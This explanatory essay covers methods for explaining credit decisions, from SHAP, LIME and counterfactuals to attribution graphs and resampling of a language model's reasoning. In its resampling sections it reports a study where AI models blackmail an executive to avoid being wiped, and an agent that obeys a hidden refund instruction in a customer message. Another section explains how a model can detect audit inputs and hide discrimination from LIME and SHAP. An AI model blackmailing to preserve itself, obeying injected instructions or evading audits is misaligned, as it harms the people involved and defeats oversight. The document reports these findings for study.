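If the bank keeps B, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. A common choice is SHAP, which uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the facts in the file as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and an average score among them.

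A simplified version of B has only three inputs. To find out what the debt ratio contributes on its own, SHAP keeps the applicant's value of 43, fills in the other two inputs from other applicants' files, runs B on each combination and averages the scores. Repeating this for every set of inputs that could be kept might give the following results.

| Facts taken from the applicant's file | Average score |
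|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Debt ratio | 0.32 |
| Late payment | 0.26 |
| Time in job | 0.22 |
| Debt ratio and late payment | 0.46 |
| Debt ratio and time in job | 0.36 |
| Late payment and time in job | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.50 |

The late payment raises the score by 0.06 when SHAP adds it first (from 0.20 to 0.26), but by 0.14 when SHAP adds it after the debt ratio (from 0.32 to 0.46). The late payment's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six possible orders.

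| Order of adding the facts | Debt ratio | Late payment | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payment, job | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Debt, job, late payment | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Late payment, debt, job | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Late payment, job, debt | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Job, debt, late payment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Job, late payment, debt | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.17** | **0.10** | **0.03** |

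The three averages add up to 0.30, exactly the difference between the applicant's 0.50 and the average applicant's 0.20. For *d* facts, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of fact *i*, *S* runs over every set of the other facts, |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v* is the average score from the first table. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

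Three facts can form 8 sets, and 20 facts can form more than a million. Zhang and Chu's mortgage network has 538 inputs, which form too many sets to try. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, therefore tries a sample of the sets and estimates the values with a weighted regression, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes.

The values depend on which applicants supply the missing facts. If the bank used only applicants it had previously denied, whose average score was 0.60, the three values would add up to −0.10, and at least one fact would appear to count in the applicant's favour. Mixing facts from different files can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. For this reason, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls SHAP's averages technically correct but causally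 misleading when facts are correlated.

A Shapley value does not show the applicant what to change. The late payment's 0.10 is an average of 0.06 and 0.14, and a real change in the file may affect the score quite differently. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that SHAP values can be tied to the prediction only if the model has no strong interactions of this kind, and proposes issuing each explanation with a card that reports such limits. Readers easily miss these limits. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a fact's contribution to judge which way to change that fact, but the contribution alone does not show this. SHAP also explains why the score is 0.50 and not 0.20, but the applicant wants to know why it was not below 0.5.

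An input can be important to a model even if it has no bearing on the real outcome. According to *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024), popular methods systematically give importance to inputs that are independent of what the model predicts. Suppose everyone's debt payments look higher in December, and B subtracts a little to compensate. The month then affects the score, so an explanation that includes it is faithful to B, even though applying in December doesn't make anyone less likely to repay a loan.

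### Straight lines and gradients

LIME describes how B behaves only on files similar to the one being explained. It makes perhaps 5,000 altered copies of the file, runs B on each, and fits a linear formula to the scores, usually giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation is the formula's coefficient for each fact.

LIME assumes that B is roughly linear near the applicant, so someone has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to use. Suppose that B scores the file at 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 when the debt ratio is 42, 43 and 44, but at 0.44 and 0.54 when it is 33 and 53. A line through the three nearby points rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of the debt ratio, while a line fitted to the points at 33, 43 and 53 rises by 0.005. The debt ratio looks four times as influential in the narrow neighbourhood as in the wide one, and the applicant, who sees only the result,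 cannot tell which one the bank chose.

Checking how well the line fits does not solve this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* varied how the model's numerical inputs were represented and compared the resulting explanations. LIME's attributions changed, but the quality of its fit stayed nearly constant.

Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. The method starts from a baseline file, such as one with no debts and no late payments, moves in a straight line towards the applicant's file, and averages the gradient along the way:

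IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the line from *b* to *x*

Here *f* is the score, *x* is the applicant's file and *b* is the baseline. Suppose part of B's score is 0.3 × *D* × *L*, where the debt ratio *D* and the late payment *L* both run from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the applicant's file. The gradient for *D* is 0.3 × *L*, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 along the line and averages 0.15. *L* also gets 0.15, and the two add up to the full 0.3.

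Integrated gradients would have returned the same two numbers if each fact had added 0.15 independently. But because the facts are multiplied, removing either one removes the whole 0.3. The method does not show this difference, and it also relies on scores for files with half a late payment, which were not in B's training data. It does not work on system A, because a rule's verdict jumps at the limit and the gradient is zero everywhere else.

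### The smallest change that would flip the verdict

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the file that would have led to the other verdict. For A, that is a debt ratio of 40 instead of 43. A counterfactual explanation addresses the applicant's question more directly than a list of contributions, and the bank can compute it without revealing how the model works.

Calling a change the "smallest" requires a way to compare a percentage point of debt with a late payment or a month in a job, and the model does not include one. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for B. If the score rises by 0.02 per point of debt, a debt ratio of 42.99 lowers it from 0.5001 to 0.4999 and the bank approves the loan. A few more weeks in the job might do the same. Because B's applicant is so close to the threshold, a small change in almost any relevant fact can serve as a counterfactual,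 so no single one can be called the reason for the denial.

In *Explanation Navigator*, seven participants assumed that the facts in the smallest change were the most important ones for the original decision. They may not be, because a minor fact can move a score across the threshold when more important facts have already brought it close. A counterfactual also describes only one version of the model, so it does not guarantee that the bank will approve a changed application next year.

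### A deterministic model with random explanations

B gives the same score every time, but two of these methods can explain that score differently on each run. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME makes its altered copies at random, so it fits its line to different data each time unless someone sets a seed. KernelSHAP usually fills in missing facts from a random sample of other applicants, and may also choose the sets of facts at random.

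In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a model predicted with high confidence that a loan applicant was a bad risk. One run of SHAP gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant gave savings, checking account and credit history.

In the same study, two runs of SHAP with a neural network and 45,000 credit records disagreed about the most important fact in 42.9 percent of comparisons. The data had only ten facts per person and SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 sets of them, so the cause was presumably the choice of 100 background applicants. A better way of choosing them reduced the figure to 32 percent. On a smaller set of German credit records, however, the fact that usually ranked first did so in about 96 percent of runs. Explanations seem to be unstable mainly when several facts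 matter about equally, because a small error then swaps their ranks. Some explanations were unstable even when the prediction was confident.

Zhou and colleagues tested tree-based models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They ran each explanation method 30 times on each of 50 people and compared the top three reasons. The table gives the average overlap between two lists, which is the number of reasons they share divided by the number of distinct reasons across both.

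| Method | German credit records | Credit card defaults |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 samples | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP, 5,000 samples | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If two lists of three reasons have two in common, their overlap is 0.5, because they share two of the four different reasons they contain. An average of 0.76 could therefore mean that nearly half of the pairs differed in one reason and the rest matched.

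TreeSHAP always gives the same answer because it computes Shapley values exactly, using the structure of the trees. It is the best remedy for tree-based models, but it does not work on a neural network like B. For B, the bank can take more samples, though quadrupling the number of samples only halves the typical error.

Setting a seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate. If another seed would have put the late payment first, the bank has only fixed which of two conflicting reasons it gives the applicant. The seed still belongs in the decision record, because an auditor needs it to reproduce the applicant's letter. Replacing the random background with a few typical applicants has a similar drawback. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, this replacement made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on the large credit data set the top three reasons differed markedly from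 those for the full background in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons.

For a single disputed decision, it is better to run SHAP many times and report how often each fact ranks first. In the study, explaining 9,000 applications took about 24 hours on one graphics card, or roughly ten seconds each, so 100 runs for one applicant would take about a quarter of an hour.

Different methods can also give different explanations for the same decision. SHAP might rank the debt ratio first, while a counterfactual might include only time in the job. Both can be correct, because SHAP divides the score among the inputs and a counterfactual identifies changes that would lead to approval. But a bank that is allowed to choose its method after seeing the results can choose the reason it prefers to give.

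A dishonest lender can go further by designing a model to deceive LIME and SHAP. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the unrealistic files these methods create. The model discriminates against real applicants but switches to harmless rules when it receives an artificial file. In tests on financial data, the attack removed the sensitive fact from the top reasons in 85 to 100 percent of cases. An auditor who can replay B on real files, changing one fact at a time and keeping the rest plausible, is harder to deceive.

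### Why an explanation rarely shows that a decision was wrong

The applicant may suspect that the denial was a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that several common methods cannot establish this, even for someone whose intuitions about lending are correct. They call a decision "epistemically correct" if the bank would reach it by applying its own threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's facts.

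Suppose a counterfactual shows that B denies the applicant at 43 percent but would approve at 42.99. If two people this similar should get the same verdict, one of the verdicts is wrong, but it may be the approval. The counterfactual therefore doesn't prove that B was wrong to deny this applicant.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. It might show that requesting a larger loan improves the chance of approval, which seems backwards. If the line fits well enough, B's estimated probability must be wrong for some file in the neighbourhood, but perhaps by too little to change any verdict. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts under which the verdict almost never changes. Most models are wrong somewhere, so these results give the bank little reason to reverse a denial. The theorems do not cover Shapley values, but they argue in a footnote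 that one version cannot reliably reveal even a nearby error, because it relies heavily on files far from the applicant's.

An applicant who can see the whole file may find that the late payment belongs to someone else, and if B approves the corrected file, the denial no longer has a basis. A counterfactual that mentions only the debt ratio would not reveal that mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise calls counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. The applicant may also have evidence that B did not use, such as a contract showing that one of the debts ends next month.

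Freiesleben and colleagues also consider disagreement among equally good models. If seven of ten versions of B deny the loan and three approve it, at least three are wrong, whatever the right verdict is. They conclude that a version picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant. However, this figure describes the training process, not the denial itself. If denial is the right verdict, the three versions that approved the loan are wrong. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it does not show what the reviewer should decide.

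The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It takes the bank's standards as given and concerns only whether B's estimate was right. An explanation showing that B used the applicant's race would be grounds for complaint even if the estimate was accurate. A rule trace can also sometimes prove an error, such as a mistyped debt limit in A.

Bank employees who review B's decisions face the same difficulty as applicants. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions between people and AI and found cases where Shapley-based explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

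### Tracing features inside a language model

All the methods so far explain the model only in terms of its inputs and outputs. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in March 2025, instead show part of the computation that produces a single token. For C, that could be the step that produces the logits for "deny" and "approve".

A language model's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using many more "features", each responding to something a person can often name, such as Texas or a request for a capital city. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. For each prompt they studied, they drew a graph showing which features were active, how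 strongly each one influenced the next, and how they affected the output. Software removes the weaker connections, and researchers group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the imitation and not Haiku itself, they tested this explanation by changing the features inside Haiku. It named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with those for California. This is strong evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct connection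 from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured just a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. Its features missed 21.7 percent of the neurons' output in Haiku, by a standard measure of error. Each graph fills the gap with "error nodes", which are corrections that nobody can interpret. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, these corrections make the imitation match the original model exactly on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. On prompts chosen to leave out the easiest tokens, the largest imitation of a smaller research model picked the same next token as the original only half the time without the corrections. When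 Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled letters, they could not trace where the refusal came from, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The original graphs also leave out how attention chooses its targets, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why. When Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, it answered "(B)". The graph showed only that it had picked up the letter B from the correct option, not how it recognised 1945 as correct. A graph of C's verdict would probably have the same gap, because C has to find the debt ratio in a long file and compare it with a limit in the instructions.

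### Attribution graphs in late 2026

Researchers have since addressed some of these gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for tracing open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later introduced replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of why attention moves information where it does.

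The unexplained part remains large. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs for the imitation on 100 prompts. In the best design, about 62 percent of the prompt's influence on the output ran entirely through features, and the rest involved error nodes.

Two leading teams have turned away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. This work still involves looking inside the model to explain particular actions, but it does not require a complete map of the model's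 features.

Other researchers question whether the imitation is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Another model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

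Both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. Telling a matching passage from random text is also a fairly easy test. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's activity from its description, and the simulation repaired only 73 percent of the damage that removing the neuron had caused. If the approach holds up, an auditor could study C's own neurons instead of an imitation that might work differently, but would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to favour "deny" for a particular file.

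## Explaining a sampled decision

C's denial is one draw from a distribution, so nobody can tell from that run alone how much the denial was due to the file and how much to chance. Resampling separates the two by running C many times on the same file and counting how often each verdict occurs. A fixed-noise counterfactual keeps the original random numbers but changes the file, which shows what C would have decided on that occasion given the changed file.

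### Counting verdicts

If the bank restarts C at the end of its original paragraph, it can read the 0.6 from the logits. To estimate how likely C is to deny the loan based on the file alone, the bank has to run C from the prompt, with a new seed and a new paragraph each time. Suppose it does this 200 times and C denies the loan 120 times. The estimated chance of denial is 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 0.07, so the true chance is probably between 0.53 and 0.67.

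The bank then deletes the late payment from the file and runs C another 200 times. If C now denies the loan 90 times, the late payment raised the chance of denial by about 0.15. The margin of error for a difference between two estimates is wider than for a single estimate, but the difference still exceeds its margin of about 0.10, so the late payment is relevant to the denial in Salmon's sense.

The bank can also keep the first few sentences of the original paragraph and have C write the rest again. Repeating this from each sentence in turn shows where in the text the odds changed.

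### One chain of thought is one sample

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying a single chain is inadequate because a reasoning model could have written many others for the same prompt. One chain cannot show whether the model would have reached the same answer through different reasoning. In conference slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues compare the chain to the activations inside a single pass through a network, because both hold the intermediate steps of a computation.

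Macar and colleagues' main test used a scenario from earlier research. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company, and reads emails revealing that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Many models respond with blackmail. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

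An initial measure of a sentence's importance compared the outcomes that followed the sentence with the outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. By this measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that a model often restates the replaced idea a few lines later, so replacing the sentence tests very little.

They therefore measured *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before an idea stayed out of the text. The software finds the sentence in the new continuation closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the two are similar enough, it resamples from that point and adds one to the count. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

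Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their complete removal changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, where zero means no change. A shift of about two to four percentage points in a yes-or-no decision with a 60 percent rate would give the same divergence. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, mattered more.

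Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. The emails also describe the coming wipe whether or not the model comments on it. The same limit applies to C, because deleting a sentence about the late payment leaves the late payment in the file. Resampling the paragraph tests only the effect of the sentence, so the bank has to change the file to test the effect of the late payment itself.

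### Edits, hints and job applicants

Earlier researchers often tested a chain of thought by inserting their own sentences. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model propose many next sentences and picking one with a desired meaning, such as doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other chains barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and for some of the desired meanings they eliminated blackmail.

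In the text right after the insertion, the model ignored 11 percent of the inserted sentences that were its own and 25 to 28 percent of the others. This pattern did not hold for mathematics, where the model ignored 32 percent of its own sentences and 9 percent of handwritten ones. An auditor therefore learns little if they type a correction into C's paragraph and see no change, since C might have responded to the same thought if it had been written in C's own words.

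To trace the influence of a hint, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the note raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they chose one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the note. They pasted the first sentence of that chain under the same question without the note, sampled 100 answers, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

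The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as they pasted more of the chain, with no jump at any one sentence. The hinted model also wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30 percent less often. If something in C's prompt biases it in this way, the effect will not come from any single sentence in its paragraph.

Macar and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to a loan decision. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level technology job. The researchers used eight résumés on which its answers varied, averaging 46 percent yes, and changed only the name to suggest a Black or white woman or man. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings.

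The yes rate rose by as much as 7.5 points because of a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant. On one résumé, noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Someone who looked only for sentences that accompany refusals would have mistaken it for the main reason.

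The model also tended to write different sentences for different names. In a separate statistical analysis without resampling, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The smallest effects are probably noise, since "Okay, let's see" lowered the yes rate by 1.6 points on one résumé and raised it by 2.0 on another.

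Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it requires. If C's paragraph has 20 sentences and 400 tokens, sampling 100 continuations from each sentence takes 2,000 runs, averaging about 200 tokens each. The bank would therefore generate about 400,000 tokens to explain a 400-token paragraph. That is reasonable for a disputed mortgage but not for every application.

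### What counts as an important sentence

In 2026, researchers looked for measures that need less computation and for clearer definitions of a step's importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a step's "advantage", the change in the expected result once the model has written that step. This value can differ greatly from one found by comparing what follows the step with what would have followed a different step.

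Suppose C mentions the late payment in 95 percent of runs, and its chance of denial is 0.62 when it does and 0.22 when it does not. Before C writes the sentence about the payment, the chance of denial is 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.22, or 0.60. Writing the sentence raises the chance by only 0.02, because C was almost certain to write it anyway. The chance is 0.40 higher than in runs that leave the sentence out. An engineer looking for the point where this run became unusual needs the 0.02 figure, while the 0.40 figure is more useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the late payment mattered.

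*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also found that consequential steps were substantially more common when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved mathematics problems with its "thinking" mode off. With thinking on, chains had hundreds of steps and sometimes more than 1,000. Resampling each step 100 times would mostly show that the step changed nothing.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that work by reading the logits for the answer at the end of each step. They found that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with negligible loss of performance. For C, the bank could check how strongly the model favoured "deny" after each sentence, which takes 20 readings instead of 2,000 runs. But a reading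 shows what C would answer if it stopped at that point, and its answer might still change if it continued.

Resampling also replaces all the later text, so it cannot show how one sentence influenced another. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes AttriCoT, which leaves the chain as written and fits a causal model of how its parts affect one another. AttriCoT is better for tracing the argument inside C's paragraph, while resampling is better for finding what changes the verdict.

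### Resampling an agent's steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies resampling to agents. In its main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

Shah's software restores the agent's state before a step, lets the agent choose again, and runs it to the end many times. Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so even an irrelevant early step appears to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than the margin of error. The result depends on the number of runs, since more runs shrink that margin and can lead the rule to pick a later step with only a tiny effect.

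Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent both misreads the order and skips a check, and each happens 30 percent of the time. In a run where both happened, rerunning the agent from the first mistake cuts the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, and rerunning it from the second cuts it to 0.3. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to more than 1. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, as SHAP does for the facts in a file. Each mistake then gets 0.455, for a total of 0.91.

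In a simulation with this structure, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. The simulations were very small, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects, so an operator would have to use simulated versions of those tools.

### Keeping the noise and changing the file

Resampling shows how often C would approve a changed file, but a rejected applicant may want to know whether C would have approved it on the day of the decision. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) both describe a method for this. They treat the decoder as a structural causal model, in which every quantity is a fixed function of its causes and some independent noise. Gumbel-max sampling adds noise to each token's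 logit and picks the token with the highest sum. The noise doesn't depend on the file, so the bank can hold it constant while changing the income.

Suppose a higher income would have cut the chance of denial from 0.6 to 0.3, with the paragraph unchanged and the temperature at 1. The logit for "deny" minus the logit for "approve" would then fall from 0.405 to −0.847. C denies the loan when this difference plus the matching difference in noise is above zero.

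| Noise for "deny" minus noise for "approve" | Share of all draws | Verdict on the real file | Verdict with the higher income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.405 | 40% | Approve | Approve |
| From −0.405 to 0.847 | 30% | Deny | Approve |
| Above 0.847 | 30% | Deny | Deny |

With a fresh draw, C would approve the improved file with probability 0.7, the total of the first two rows. But the applicant was denied, which rules out the first row. The other two rows are equally likely, so under the same noise the higher income would have led to approval with probability 0.5. If the bank logged the noise, the outcome can be determined exactly. If the logged difference was 0.2, which is in the middle row, C would have approved the loan. If it was 1.0, which is in the last row, C would still have denied it.

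The bank can recover the noise from the random number generator's state at each step alone, which Chatzi and colleagues save. If nobody saved the state, Ravfogel and colleagues' method randomly draws noise from the values that would have produced the recorded tokens. Each draw gives one possible history, and in the loan example about half of these histories would end in approval.

The same method can test a change to the model with the input held fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated earlier sentences about the museum using the inferred noise. Only 55 percent of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and other details often changed too. A bank could use this method to check whether an updated version of C would have reversed a particular denial.

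### When the paragraph changes too

The loan calculation kept C's paragraph fixed, which isolates the direct effect of income on the verdict. But if the paragraph calls the income low, it contradicts the new file. Regenerating the paragraph gives the total effect of income, but small changes then spread through the text. Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a generated story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The new story at first matched the original almost word for word, but it ended with a reunion with a lost love instead of the original's lonely ending.

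Across 4,000 altered answers, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did. But once two paragraphs differ in length, their tokens no longer line up. The noise used to sample C's verdict at token 401 might now be used to sample a comma, and the new verdict would get noise that originally affected another word. The bank can avoid this by giving the verdict a separate seed.

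Other researchers have used this approach. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded noise to produce alternative versions of student writing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the approach to an agent and its environment, to find what would have happened if the user had worded a request differently.

Paired counterfactuals can also reveal bias that summary statistics miss. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent 114 people with census details such as sex, occupation and income. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed each person's sex and kept the sampling noise fixed, income usually stayed the same or fell for men changed to women, and usually stayed the same or rose for women changed to men.

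### Why more data cannot settle the answer

The 0.5 figure depends on how the decoder turns noise into tokens. Suppose it draws one number between 0 and 1 and always lists "deny" first. It then denies the real file if the number is below 0.6 and the improved file if it is below 0.3. Half of the draws that deny the real file would therefore approve the improved one, the same share as with Gumbel noise.

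Now suppose the decoder lists the more probable token first. On the real file it still denies when the draw is below 0.6, but on the improved file "approve" comes first, so it approves when the draw is below 0.7. Every applicant denied on the real file would have been approved with the higher income. However, an applicant who drew 0.8 was approved on the real file and would have been denied with the higher income. Both decoders deny 60 percent of the real files and 30 percent of the improved ones, so we cannot distinguish them by ordinary runs, however many we do.

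Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give a similar example and propose a condition, called counterfactual stability, that excludes such results. Under this condition, an outcome may switch from one option to another only if the second option's probability has grown relative to the first's. Here the probability of approval rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while that of denial falls by half, so a denial may become an approval, but an approval may not become a denial. Gumbel-max sampling meets this condition, though Chatzi and colleagues warn that it can fail to do so if the decoder first discards unlikely tokens, as many decoders do.

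With only two possible verdicts, every stable decoder gives the answer 0.5. The frequencies alone allow anything from 0.5 to 1, so this is the answer least favourable to the claim that income made the difference. With a third verdict, such as referral to a person, stable decoders can give different answers.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) rejects this construction as a general account, because people intend a language model to be a probabilistic system and treat the decoder's inner workings as an implementation detail. On this view, the denial is no evidence of what C would have done with a different prompt. To find out, the bank should run C on the new file, which gives 0.7. This works on any commercial model and requires no access to the noise. Beckers adds that stability favours answers close to the original, which is unhelpful for counterfactual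 explanations because they look for changes that produce a different outcome.

Beckers is right about the general question of how C treats a higher income. But C ran on a real machine with a particular decoder and draw of noise, and if the bank kept both, what it would have produced at a higher income is a matter of fact. The 0.5 applies more narrowly, to a bank that knows its decoder but has lost the noise. A bank that adopts the Gumbel model only because it is convenient should not present 0.5 as a finding about the applicant's case.

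### Keeping the meaning instead of the wording

Inferring the noise from an observed token always makes that token more likely in the counterfactual. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the same token can mean something else in a new situation. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. The token-level method makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its first choice suggested caution.

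Their alternative has three steps:

1. Label the observed action with its meaning, here "cautious", and infer the noise behind that meaning.
2. Use this noise to predict the meaning of the agent's choice in the new scene.
3. Choose among the available actions, favouring those that fit the predicted meaning and that the model was likely to take anyway.

They tested this on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after altering the model to write about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4 percent of cases with their method and 40 percent with the token-level one. When they changed a word in the prompts for online comments, the main emotion changed in 2 percent of cases with their method and 32 percent with the token-level one. With categories devised by another language model, the figures for the comments were 27 and 54 percent.

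These tests favour the new method because they score how well a chosen meaning is preserved, which is what the method is designed to do. The results do not show that the altered model *would* have kept the profession. The method also needs many samples, and someone has to choose the categories. The objection matters little for C's verdict as long as "deny" always means denial. It would matter if C answered with an option number and the bank later reordered the options, or if an agent could express one decision in many ways.

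### Choosing a method for each question

| Who asks | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What are my chances if I apply again with a higher income? | Fresh runs on the changed file |
| Applicant | Would a higher income have got me the loan that day? | Fixed-noise counterfactual with the logged noise |
| Operator | Which sentence or step led to this outcome? | Resampling from each sentence or step |
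| Operator | Would the new version of the model have reversed this denial? | Fixed-noise counterfactual with the new weights |
| Auditor | Does C deny one group more often than another with the same finances? | Resampling many files with only the group changed |
| Auditor | Is the bank's answer about a particular applicant correct? | Recomputing the counterfactual from the decision record |

The bank should give an applicant both of the first two answers. With a noise difference of 1.0, a higher income would not have changed the original verdict. An applicant who heard only that might not reapply after a raise, even though the next application would have a 70 percent chance of approval. If the bank gave only the 70 percent figure, the applicant might assume that the higher income would have led to approval the first time, which the bank can disprove from the log.

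## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its decision

System C produces a plain-English paragraph with each verdict. The paragraph takes very little space to store, and it is probably the first thing a complaints officer will read. Researchers rely on such text too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument would fail if the text did not accurately describe how a model reached its answer. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

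### Reasoning before the verdict and reasons given afterwards

C's verdict depends partly on the paragraph it has just written, so that paragraph can help cause a denial. If the bank asks C the next day why it denied the loan, C writes a new explanation, which cannot have affected the earlier denial. The new explanation may still be right, but the bank has to check it against other evidence.

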